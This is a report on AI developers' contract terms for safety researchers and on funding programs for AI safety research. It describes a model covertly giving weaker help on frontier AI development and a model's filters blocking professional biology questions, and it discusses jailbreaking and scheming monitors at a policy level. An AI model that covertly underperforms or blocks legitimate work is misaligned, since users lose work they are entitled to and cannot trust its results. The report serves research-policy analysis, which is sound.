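Researchers can experiment on a downloaded open-weight model without telling its developer, but to use a hosted model they have to accept the developer's contract terms. Companies wrote most of these terms with business customers and criminals in mind. As a result, some ordinary research methods, such as attacking a model's safeguards, violate the terms unless the company has agreed to the research.

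### OpenAI's early access terms

Researchers who tested o3-mini before its release accepted a short list of conditions on top of OpenAI's normal business terms. They could use the model only for safety research, a term OpenAI did not define. It clearly covered automated tests for dangerous answers, like the ones a Spanish team ran, and clearly excluded a study of whether the model could tutor schoolchildren, but it was unclear whether a study of political bias would qualify. Researchers also could not share their access, so a co-author without approval could analyze the answers but not send prompts.

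OpenAI could read prompts and answers to enforce the terms. This is no burden for most red-teamers, but it is for researchers with secret test questions, because the company being tested can see them, and for researchers whose prompts contain participants' personal details.

OpenAI could also change the service or withdraw any part of it without notice. A study that repeats the same test every week might therefore never be completed, though a benchmark that takes an afternoon still could be. The clause would also have let OpenAI cut off a researcher whose early results were embarrassing. It is unclear whether anyone lost access this way.

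The strictest clause barred researchers from training any model on o3-mini's outputs, distilling (training one model to imitate another), and trying to extract OpenAI's technology. A researcher could test an existing lie detector on o3-mini's answers but couldn't use those answers to train a new one. It also blocked weak-to-strong experiments with o3-mini as the teacher, and any study of how much of the model a rival could copy through the API.

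Researchers also had to respect other people's copyright and privacy. This requirement is reasonable, but it makes testing a model for memorized private data legally delicate, because a successful test produces that data.

OpenAI could freely use any feedback that participants chose to give. Academics who planned to publish anyway lost little by this, but a researcher hoping to patent a new safeguard would have had a reason not to mention it.

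### What credit recipients agree to

Recipients of OpenAI's $1,000 credits use the ordinary API under its usual rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Both phrases already appeared in a copy of the policies from late 2025.

These bans are hard to reconcile with the access program, which invites proposals on red-teaming. OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited". A project it approves for credits would most naturally count as solicited, although OpenAI tells recipients that the usage policies still apply to them. A researcher who pays for the same experiment can't cite any such approval.

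OpenAI's policies allow research, evaluation and benchmarking in general, so asking GPT-6 a thousand dangerous questions and counting the refusals is probably acceptable, at least for an approved project. Repeating the test with prompts designed to defeat the refusals would break the rule on safeguards. OpenAI can make exceptions for specific partners case by case, sometimes with written terms, but its policies don't describe how academics can request one.

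The rules on training are looser than they were for early access. The API contract that OpenAI published in May 2025 bars customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with its products. It makes an exception for models that classify or organize data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. So a professor could train a filter for harmful text on GPT's answers. Releasing the filter would be riskier, because OpenAI has its own moderation tool and could regard the filter as a competitor. If the professor kept it private for that reason, other researchers couldn't check the work on the filter itself.

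OpenAI spelled out what counts as training in an update that took effect in November 2026. Customers may not use its models to produce training data, grade answers or supply rewards for any model intended as a substitute for OpenAI's. A researcher can still use GPT-6 to grade a benchmark, but may not use the same grades to improve an open chatbot that people might choose over ChatGPT, even to make it safer. Small models built only for an experiment are probably fine, since nobody would use them as a substitute.

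The rule also applies if someone later trains a model on an evaluation's outputs. Researchers who want to publish thousands of answers so that others can check their results therefore have to wonder who might train on them. OpenAI separately forbids bypassing its protections to extract the reasoning it hides from users, so outsiders studying whether a model's written reasoning is honest can use only the reasoning OpenAI shows them.

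### Suspensions and appeals

OpenAI can suspend a customer who breaks these rules. Under the 2025 contract, it must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer, but can suspend them without notice when necessary. In its program FAQ, OpenAI tells researchers who think it has banned them by mistake to appeal through its help center, but doesn't say how long an appeal takes.

Credits expire after a year, so a slow appeal could use up much of an award. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) also let the company cancel the balance of a suspended account. If a lab runs all its projects through one account, a suspension over a red-teaming experiment could also cut off access for a harmless translation study.

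### Publishing without approval

Credit recipients do not need OpenAI's approval before they publish. On the program page, OpenAI tells applicants to read its *Sharing & publication policy*, where it welcomes research on the API, including its weaknesses, safety problems and biases. The policy's sample wording refers to GPT-3, but the 2025 contract still lists the policy among the rules customers must follow. The contract also gives customers ownership of the model's answers, so researchers can quote them in a paper.

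OpenAI asks researchers to report any safety or security problem immediately through its vulnerability disclosure program, but its policy sets no waiting period before publication. When a publication concerns security or misuse, OpenAI says it may take "appropriate actions to protect our users", which could mean fixing the flaw or doing something the researcher would not welcome. These terms are still much freer than those for assessors inside OpenAI, whose reports the company can redact. The fast grants also gave researchers freedom to publish, since OpenAI expected winners to make their results public.

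The contract bars either side from publicly discussing its relationship with the other without written permission. Read literally, this would cover a line in a paper thanking OpenAI for credits, which many journals would expect authors to include. OpenAI is unlikely to enforce the clause against such acknowledgments, but it would be better to exempt funding disclosures explicitly.

### Anthropic's and Google's terms

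Anthropic allows some of the same work with permission. Its *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking, or getting a model to produce harmful outputs by defeating its safeguards, "without prior authorization". It also requires authorization to train any AI model on Claude's outputs, even one that doesn't compete with Claude. This is stricter than OpenAI's current rule, because even a tiny model trained on Claude's answers for a single experiment needs permission. Anthropic's commercial terms separately bar customers from building competing products or training competing models without its express approval.

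Under Anthropic's usage policy, a researcher who triggers a safeguard has not necessarily broken the rules. Anthropic can respond to suspected violations with a warning, slower service or a suspension. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, an automated summary of the contract, the company accepts no liability for suspending a customer. The usage policy also bars "sustained and needless" cruelty toward Anthropic's models, though "needless" presumably leaves room for experiments on how Claude behaves under pressure.

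Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) bans attempts to bypass safety features, extract Google's models or develop competing ones. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* reports that the March 2026 version still prohibits competing models and reverse engineering. Under the 2024 terms, researchers could lower some safety settings when they had a good reason, though Google might review the application. Google can also make exceptions to its prohibited uses for scientific or educational work, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

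| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeating safeguards | Forbidden, with exceptions for approved partners | Forbidden without prior authorization | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for science |
| Training on outputs | Forbidden for substitutes for OpenAI's models | Forbidden for any model without authorization | Forbidden for competing models |
| Copying the model itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
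| Company's use of API prompts to improve its products | Only if the customer agrees | No training on customers' content | Yes on the free service outside much of Europe, no on the paid service |

The last row matters to anyone who designs tests, because Google can use prompts from its free service to improve its models, and human reviewers may read them. If a researcher's unpublished questions end up in the training data, a later model may do well because it was trained on them. It is unclear whether Google treats work paid for with academic credits as free or paid.

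Scientists in Anthropic's AI for Science program, which is not a safety program, must take part in surveys and interviews. Anthropic may publish anonymized findings from these surveys and interviews.

### The developers' case for the rules

The best argument for requiring researchers to get permission in advance is that it lets the developer check who is asking. Without that check, a developer often can't tell a researcher from a criminal, because both might ask a model to write malware in fifty different ways, and a criminal can easily claim to be doing research.

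Jailbreaks can also disrupt the developer's business. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently after learning of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. To comply, Anthropic still had to disable both models for all customers. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company restored them 19 days later with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. A company that has been through this will be nervous about strangers publishing jailbreaks, but it also has a good reason to want friendly researchers to find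 them first.

OpenAI has a safety argument for limiting training on its models' outputs. A model trained to imitate GPT-6 can pick up its abilities without its safeguards. This risk is real when someone plans to release the copy, but much smaller when a doctoral student trains a small model and never deploys it. The rule also protects OpenAI's business. The privacy argument for restricting experiments that extract personal information from a model is stronger, because the people concerned never agreed to take part.

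Companies could let researchers test models under published rules and punish only those who break them, as many software companies do for security research.

### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that AI companies offer researchers a safe harbor. They noted that many published findings about weaknesses in AI models, including jailbreaks, came from work that the companies' terms prohibited. They also acknowledged that companies often enforced those terms laxly. A written ban therefore doesn't show that the research stopped.

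Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research, and said Midjourney had done so most often. They gave no total and kept most details private to protect the researchers. The example they named was an artist whose tests suggested that Midjourney's system copied existing images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees. These cases are good evidence that suspensions happened, but little evidence of how common they were among academics studying AI safety.

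The paper compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their usage policies. The paper found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several of the seven had promised not to punish people who reported security flaws, but the promises mainly covered traditional problems such as break-ins to other users' accounts, and usually did not cover a chatbot that produces hate speech or gives dangerous advice. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research*, a policy brief based on the paper, concluded that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection.

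Longpre and colleagues asked for two kinds of protection. One was a legal safe harbor, in which a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, protect users' privacy and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of whether they had acted in good faith. The main American laws at issue were the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized computer access, and a part of copyright law that covers breaking digital locks. The promise would not protect researchers from criminal prosecution, which companies do not control.

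A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, since a promise not to sue does little for researchers who have lost access to the model. Companies could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers and give them traceable API keys, with the institution responsible for any misuse. Or companies could keep approving researchers themselves but offer a transparent appeals process and reinstate those they had wrongly suspended. The first option takes more power away from the companies, though they could still undermine it by choosing only friendly universities.

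The paper argued that this protection would not help criminals, because only people who had followed the rules could claim it. That is convincing for lawsuits, which happen after the event, but less so for account suspensions. If a company waits to find out whether a suspicious user is a researcher before suspending the account, it may give a criminal time to finish.

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though the authors thought the scope was still ambiguous. This was a real concession, but it is hard to reconcile with the ban on unsolicited safety testing that was in OpenAI's usage policies by late 2025, and OpenAI doesn't explain there how the two fit together.

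*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), by three of the same authors, also took the argument to policymakers. It noted that Congress had encouraged protection for security researchers but had not yet done the same for people studying AI safety.

### What protection exists in 2026

In January 2026, HackerOne, which connects businesses with people who find flaws in their systems, launched a safe harbor for good-faith AI research (HackerOne, 2026). It is the nearest thing to an industry standard. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action, to give researchers limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support them if someone else sues. These promises cover much of the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

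Adoption is voluntary, though, and a company can protect research only on systems it owns or controls. HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer in its announcement but did not say Anthropic or any other frontier developer had adopted the new safe harbor. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI, for example, commissions work from a network of red-teamers it selects.

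In 2022, the US Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the computer fraud law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this does not necessarily cover all AI research. For example, someone who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm has found a serious flaw, but may not have done security research as the department defines it.

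Researchers can report safety and security flaws to developers. Under its publication policy, OpenAI directs both kinds of report to its disclosure program. Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks and other safety issues by email, and runs a private program that rewards people for finding vulnerabilities in its models. For security flaws, it asks researchers to do only what is needed to prove the problem and to coordinate the timing of publication. These channels help once someone has found a flaw, but they don't guarantee that researchers can keep their accounts while looking for one.

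An academic who wants to jailbreak a leading model in 2026 should get written permission first. This works for a planned study, but it works less well for a researcher who finds something worrying by chance and wants to follow it up the same day.

### Limits on biology, cybersecurity and AI development

The newest restrictions are built into the products. When Fable 5's filters flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, a less powerful Claude model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In August 2026, Anthropic said biology and chemistry researchers would be limited to its Opus models for now, because Fable would keep blocking professional biology questions.

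A safety researcher who tests Fable on laboratory work with viruses will mostly be testing Anthropic's filters, which switch some requests to Opus. The switching is a nuisance for most biologists, but a safety researcher who doesn't record when it happens will report some of Opus's answers as Fable's.

Anthropic offers exemptions. People can apply to its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program for adjusted safeguards, and its usage policy permits security testing of systems the tester owns or has permission to test. The company is also working with the US government to give life-science professionals access to its most powerful class of models, and had enrolled the first participants by August. It is unclear whether an academic who studies misuse rather than biology would qualify. An uplift study would fit especially poorly, since its participants are supposed to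 be novices and the program is for professionals.

The biggest protest was over a restriction on a model's help with AI development. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page document that the model would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Anthropic would not tell users when this happened, and it expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

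The covert limits on Claude Fable 5 were a bad idea for research, even at that scale. A researcher measuring how well Fable could automate AI research could not have told whether the model was weak or covertly limited. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the limits "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-science" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

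Anthropic apologized within about a day. It explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. It then made the limits visible, sending flagged requests to an older model and giving API users a reason for each refusal (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Researchers can now exclude those answers from their data, but the underlying restriction remained.

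Location can rule out access entirely, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all limit their services to supported countries, and the terms described here contain no general exemption for research. OpenAI can suspend a customer who uses the API from an unsupported country, so an international team may have to run all its experiments from one country. Identity checks seem to be a smaller problem so far. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*, Anthropic's July 2026 wording covers consumer accounts, while separate commercial agreements govern API use.

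These limits make some experiments impossible without special permission, though it is much less clear how many academic safety projects they have stopped. Lambert objected to losing access for his work, but he builds open models and did not describe a particular safety study that had failed. An academic's refused request for an exemption would be better evidence, and companies could help by publishing how many researchers apply and how many they turn down.

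### Self-censorship

Researchers may also avoid work that the rules allow or companies would tolerate. Longpre and colleagues heard that some chose milder attacks, such as testing text when images or software tools might have revealed worse problems. Others waited to see what happened to the first people who tried a method, or shared their findings only with close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers worried about hurting their chances of being hired by the companies.

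This is plausible, especially for students who hope to work at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who were campaigning for better protection and may have been more likely to notice stories that supported it. The authors pointed out a bias in the other direction, since they spoke to people who had chosen to do safety research and missed those who had been scared off. A survey would need to include researchers who abandoned projects and ask whether they did so because of the contract, the cost or something else.

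## Which research topics did the programs favor?

The developers' programs favored quite different topics. OpenAI designed its fast grants around the supervision of future superhuman systems, while the AI Safety Fund mostly paid for tests of whether current models are dangerous. OpenAI's credit program had the broadest list of topics, including fairness and social impact, but by far the smallest awards. None of the three programs asked for research on how AI companies behave.

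### Sorting the projects

Funders use words like "safety" and "alignment" differently, so comparing their programs requires a common set of categories. Six cover most of the work:

- dangerous-capability testing: whether a model can do something harmful or help people do it, including uplift studies
- oversight: how to supervise AI systems and keep them doing what people intend
- interpretability: what happens inside a model
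- robustness: whether a system or its safeguards hold up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions
- fairness and social effects: how AI affects different groups, jobs and everyday life
- governance and corporate conduct: how governments and companies manage AI, and how the companies behave

Each project counts once, under its main research question about AI. A test of whether a chatbot can help someone make a virus therefore counts as dangerous-capability testing, even if it involves biology. Projects that fit no category count as "other".

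Funders don't always pay for research on every topic they invite, so calls for proposals and awards need separate counts. In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), for example, the National Science Foundation said some systems might need new methods for reverse-engineering and interpreting a model's internal logic, but none of the 11 projects it described when it announced awards is mainly about interpretability.

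### The AI Safety Fund's awards

The subject breakdown of the fund's 11 awards of December 2025 depends heavily on how the projects are classified. Four seem to be on biology, three on cybersecurity, three on AI agents and one on adversarial robustness. But only two of the four biology titles, from the California Institute of Technology and Faculty AI, mention biological threats. SecureBio's project is about agents carrying out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and FutureHouse's is about experimental design. These two look like biology projects mainly because the organizations usually work in that field.

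Two projects also fit more than one subject. SecureBio's is about agents and probably biology, and the University of Illinois is testing the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. If both count as agent projects, agents become the largest group, with five awards, and biology falls to three.

Sorting the awards by research question gives a more consistent result. Six awards are for dangerous-capability testing and went to SecureBio, Illinois, Faculty AI, FutureHouse, Morgan State University and Nemesys Insights. Three are for oversight: Apollo Research's monitors for scheming, the Institute for Decentralized AI's work on networks of agents, and the University of Toronto's study of sanctions. FAR.AI's project probably belongs under robustness, though the term "safety-adversary gap" in its title is not defined there.

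Caltech's project uses AI to detect dangerous proteins, which could protect people from biological attacks. It counts as "other" because, unlike the rest, it doesn't test or improve the safety of an AI model.

Three more cases are debatable:

- Faculty AI's automated red-teaming might test how well safeguards resist attack, which would make it robustness research.
- FutureHouse's title promises "Benchmarks for Responsible Innovation", so the project may be as much about useful abilities as dangerous ones.
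- Toronto's project sounds like governance because it is about sanctions and regulation, but the systems being regulated are groups of AI agents, not companies.

Dangerous-capability testing would still be the largest category, with four awards, if the Faculty AI and FutureHouse projects were classified elsewhere. Judging by their titles, none of the projects plausibly belongs under interpretability or fairness.

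The awards match the calls fairly closely. The AI Safety Fund's three calls listed 15 topics: seven on dangerous-capability testing, four on oversight, three on robustness and one on forecasting how AI will affect cybersecurity. The main difference is in robustness, where no winning title mentions removing hazardous knowledge from models or protecting open-weight models' safeguards, although the fund had invited both in its biosecurity call.

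Much of the unfunded work would have built or tested protections. The Frontier Model Forum said in 2024 that the open rounds would prioritize identifying risks, assessing ways to address them, and putting protections in place. Judging by the titles, most of the money went to measuring risks. The one-year limit may be part of the reason, since a team can plausibly finish a benchmark in a year, while researchers have tried for much longer to build a safeguard that withstands determined attackers, without success. The fund may also have received few good proposals for work on protections.

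### What each program invited

The developers' programs described the research they wanted in different ways. The table uses the same categories to count the topics in each call, and includes a 2021 call from the funder Open Philanthropy for comparison.

| Topics invited | Fast grants | AI Safety Fund | OpenAI credits | Open Philanthropy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
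| Oversight | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Fairness and social effects | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and corporate conduct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other or unclear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 15 | 7 | 4 |

The four oversight topics in the fast grants were weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight, honesty, and chain-of-thought faithfulness. Chain-of-thought faithfulness could also count as interpretability. OpenAI's "evals and testbeds" topic is too vague to classify, because an evaluation can measure almost anything.

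The topics of the winning projects are mostly unknown. One exception is a joint award to Zhiyuan Li of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton, who planned to study the theory behind weak-to-strong generalization and design better algorithms for it, according to TTIC's *Research Highlight*. The project suited OpenAI's call very well but would have suited the more applied AI Safety Fund poorly. One award out of 50 is weak evidence about the rest, particularly since universities may be more likely to publicize grants on a topic the funder has just made famous.

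OpenAI's credit program is the only one of the three to invite work on fairness and social effects. In its grants portal, OpenAI asks how to set performance criteria for fairness and representation, and how to measure AI's effects on different groups of people. It also invites ideas from philosophy, cognitive science and sociolinguistics, which count as "other" here. The table uses the portal's list of topics, not the one in the newer application form.

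Counting topics overstates this program's importance to fairness research. The program gave $1,000 awards, while the smallest fast grant was $100,000, and it is unclear how many of the awards went to fairness research.

### Funders that don't sell models

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, posted its call, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, in October 2021, more than two years before the fast grants. Researchers could apply for up to $1 million over two years. Beckstead and Bergal, who wrote the main part of the call, asked for work in four areas: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. They required a three-page progress report every six months, while OpenAI later asked only for short quarterly emails.

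Open Philanthropy recommended $15.7 million for these projects and listed 23 recipients, almost all at universities. If the list is complete, the average was about $680,000 per recipient. Eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback and five on interpretability, but only two on measuring and forecasting risks. Open Philanthropy listed the remaining recipient, Chelsea Finn of Stanford, under "other".

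The NSF program instead sought systems with clearly specified safety guarantees, backed by mathematical proof or rigorous experiments. It offered up to $800,000 over three years for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million over four years for larger ones, giving academics far more time than the AI Safety Fund allowed. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of almost $1 million each.

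| Projects funded | AI Safety Fund, 2025 | Open Philanthropy | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Robustness | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Fairness and social effects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and corporate conduct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 23 | 11 |

NSF and the AI Safety Fund meant different things by "robustness". Most of NSF's projects are about robots, vehicles, power grids and other systems that may meet conditions their designers didn't expect. The University of Virginia's project, for example, creates rare but realistic traffic situations to find failures in self-driving software. NSF ruled out research on defending systems against adversaries, whereas the AI Safety Fund's robustness topics were mostly about deliberate attacks on safeguards.

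Only two of NSF's projects are clearly about generative AI. Harvard researchers are seeking mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT won't stray from their intended behavior. Researchers at UCLA and Illinois are developing ways to verify and enforce safety constraints on what AI systems generate, partly to prevent bias and discrimination. Their project is mainly about how to guarantee safe behavior, though it could count as fairness research.

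These two comparisons are not fully independent, because Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the program, a quarter of the $20 million NSF planned to spend on it in 2023 and 2024. The program's projects still look very different from Open Philanthropy's own, which suggests that NSF's requirements and usual applicants mattered more than Open Philanthropy's funding.

### Older priorities and newer ones

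Most of the research agenda for OpenAI's fast grants predates the program. All four areas in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call have some counterpart in it, and interpretability and honesty appear in both calls under nearly the same names. Beckstead and Bergal sought work on human feedback for tasks where good feedback would otherwise be too difficult or expensive to get, which is the problem scalable oversight tries to solve. They were already worried about AI systems more capable than the people who design them.

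The people and institutions overlapped too. Samuel Bowman of New York University received one of Open Philanthropy's grants for human feedback, and the AI Safety Fund later recommended a paper he had led on scalable oversight, which it credited to Anthropic. Seven of the 13 institutions in OpenAI's partial list of fast grant payments had also had a researcher funded by Open Philanthropy, though not necessarily the same one. At TTIC, for example, Open Philanthropy had funded David McAllester rather than Li. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, since both funders favored leading computer science departments.

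Weak-to-strong generalization is more plausibly OpenAI's own contribution. When Burns previewed the experiment in December 2023, he called it a new research direction for alignment. Other funders have since supported work that uses it. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* lists a project by Nicholas Tomlin of the University of California, Berkeley, on using weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman AI in games such as chess and Go. Open Philanthropy funded FAR.AI's grant program with a $12 million grant.

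The AI Safety Fund's emphasis on biological and cyber misuse is more distinctive. Open Philanthropy's 2021 interest in measuring risks was mainly about models that pursue the wrong objective or develop unexpected abilities, and it listed only two grants in that area. The companies behind the fund must decide whether each new model is safe to release, and misuse tests can help them do so. But organizations other than developers were also interested in such tests. In its biosecurity call, the fund recommended work by the research organization RAND and by CLTR, a British think tank, as well as papers by OpenAI and Anthropic. By 2025, Open Philanthropy had a separate call for better capability evaluations.

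The programs differed more clearly on interpretability. In Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a 2025 call with a budget of roughly $40 million, seven of the 21 research areas were about making models more transparent. The AI Safety Fund didn't ask for such work and, judging by its project titles, didn't fund any. This is probably because it focused on deployed frontier models, and academics can't examine the internals of most of them. OpenAI invited interpretability research in its fast grants, so the difference doesn't reflect a general dislike of the subject among developers.

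Open Philanthropy was also more skeptical of ambitious schemes for controlling superintelligence. It set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, although it wanted safety methods that might keep working on superhuman systems. It acknowledged that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". OpenAI probably had the same bias, since the fast grants' topics closely matched its own team's plans.

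A newer shared interest is the risk from many AI agents interacting. Two of the AI Safety Fund's 2025 awards are on this subject, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* announces a program with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency. Schmidt Sciences, a donor to the AI Safety Fund, includes the same risks in its research agenda, and Eric Schmidt helped pay for the fast grants. Because the same donors back both company and independent programs, it is often hard to say whether a priority came from a developer or a philanthropist.

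### Jobs, harms and company behavior

Neither the fast grants nor the AI Safety Fund covered how AI affects work, what harm models do in everyday use, or how AI companies behave. Funders may have avoided these subjects, researchers may not have applied to study them, or the programs' scope may have been too narrow to include them.

The programs' narrow purpose best explains why they gave little attention to work and the economy. The fast grants were for the alignment of superhuman AI, and the AI Safety Fund's calls were for technical research, so a labor economist had little reason to apply to either. There was no shortage of applicants, since more than 400 people and organizations responded when OpenAI asked for economic policy ideas in its *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026).

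OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) names the 14 winners. About seven projects are on economic and social effects, including employment, taxes, benefits and the energy demands of data centers. Three are on governance, and the other four are mostly on uses of AI, such as organizing medical records in Brazilian public hospitals. OpenAI is providing $1 million in cash, about $71,000 per project, and up to $1 million in API credits. Most of the winners are think tanks and other policy organizations, so the program gives less support to academics than its subject might suggest.

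OpenAI also influenced the questions by publishing its own policy ideas in April 2026 and inviting applicants to test, challenge or build on them. Two of the winning projects examine a "Right to AI", an idea with obvious appeal for a company that sells access to AI, though the researchers could still conclude that it is a bad idea. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* describes another program, which covers measuring AI's economic effects and supporting workers through disruption.

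Research on harms after release has received more money. OpenAI committed $5 million to independent research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17 (*Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*, 2026). It expects the effects to depend on how teenagers use AI, their circumstances and the support they get from families, schools and technology providers. A study of ChatGPT's design would presumably qualify. This is a substantial commitment to a subject that could embarrass OpenAI, though its choice of projects will show how willing it is to fund research on the most uncomfortable questions.

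The largest gap remains research on company behavior. None of the 14 policy projects appears to examine, for example, whether a developer kept its safety promises, whether commercial pressure shortened its testing, or how its lobbying changed a law. The closest is the Institute for Security and Technology's plan for classifying incidents in which AI systems improve themselves uncontrollably, which includes ways for developers to warn one another and the government. The plan would help companies respond to such incidents, but it doesn't examine whether companies caused them.

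The AI Safety Fund's assurance to critics of its funders protected those who wanted to do technical research, but no call for proposals suited those who wanted to study the funders themselves. A historian or sociologist studying OpenAI needs documents, interviews and time, so the company's credits would be little help.

NSF's program and Open Philanthropy's alignment grants didn't fund such studies either, so the developers' interest in selling models can't be the whole explanation. Technical programs attract technical proposals regardless of the funder. But Open Philanthropy also had a separate call for AI governance research, while the developers' nearest equivalent, OpenAI's policy grants, was about what society should do as AI advances. Developers have sometimes supported a wider range of fields through other organizations, such as the UK AI Security Institute, whose Alignment Project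 awards extend to economics and cognitive science.

A shortage of applicants is harder to rule out as an explanation for this subject than for labor economics. Researchers who investigate a company may refuse its money to protect their credibility, or assume applying would be a waste of time. The topics of rejected proposals would show whether anyone proposed this subject, but neither OpenAI nor the Frontier Model Forum has published them.

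## Did the programs pull academic work toward developers' priorities?

The topics that OpenAI and the AI Safety Fund paid for overlap with the developers' own research plans, but they could overlap even if no academic had changed research direction. No published study appears to have tested whether any did, but researchers have measured industry funding in neighboring fields, and economists have estimated what it takes to get scientists to switch topics. These findings give a rough idea of how plausible it is that the programs pulled academic work toward developers' priorities.

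### Two views of the money

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) argue in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that professors need grants, so they adapt their research questions to suit funders. A company that funds enough of a field can then determine what the field studies, even if it doesn't mean to and no one is dishonest. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about AI safety in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They write that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI now "drive AI's research agenda", favoring research on the alignment and testing of models over research on the harms of products in use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that industry manipulation of technology research is "already well underway".

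On this view, even small fast grants matter because they are part of a much larger pull toward developers' priorities. The companies also own the models. Simon Chesterman and Loy Hui Chieh argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or contest systems that developers keep secret.

When OpenAI's fast grants opened, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped set them up, wrote that aligning superhuman models would take new approaches and that new researchers could make "enormous contributions". If that is right, the program was meant to draw academics into the field, and doing so was not a fault. A defender could add that grantees were free to publish what they found, and that Open Philanthropy, which sells no models, had asked for much the same research two years earlier.

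The two sides disagree about whether the subject deserved more researchers. Both tend to assume that the money drew researchers to it, which is the claim that evidence could test.

### How influence could work

A program could change academic work in at least five ways, and each would leave different traces.

| Route | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing proposals to fit a call | Winners' proposals depart from their earlier papers, and they carry out the new work | Winners continue projects they already had under way |
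| Dependence on one company's models | Researchers with credits drop questions that those models can't answer | They ask the same questions as before, or test several companies' models |
| Meetings and mentoring | Topics move toward a mentor's own work after contact begins | Topics had already moved before the contact |
| Hiring | Students who want company jobs switch to developers' topics more than other students do | Both groups of students switch equally |
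| Reluctance to criticize | Grantees report milder findings about the funder's models than unfunded researchers do | Grantees are just as harsh |

The 2,700 applications for fast grants show that many people were willing to write a proposal on superhuman AI. But a proposal takes little work, and a professor can often describe an existing project in a funder's terms. Someone who already studies how models learn from mislabeled data could present their next paper as work on weak-to-strong generalization. Universities may add to the pressure to describe work this way. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) recommends that universities stop counting industry-supported funding as a sign of good performance, because of its possible effects on academic freedom.

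Dependence on a company's models is easier to observe, since papers name the models they use, but it matters only if it changes the research question. A researcher who measures refusals on GPT-6 instead of Claude because the credits were free is still studying refusals. The question does change when a researcher gives up on a lie detector that reads a model's activations because credits don't provide access to them.

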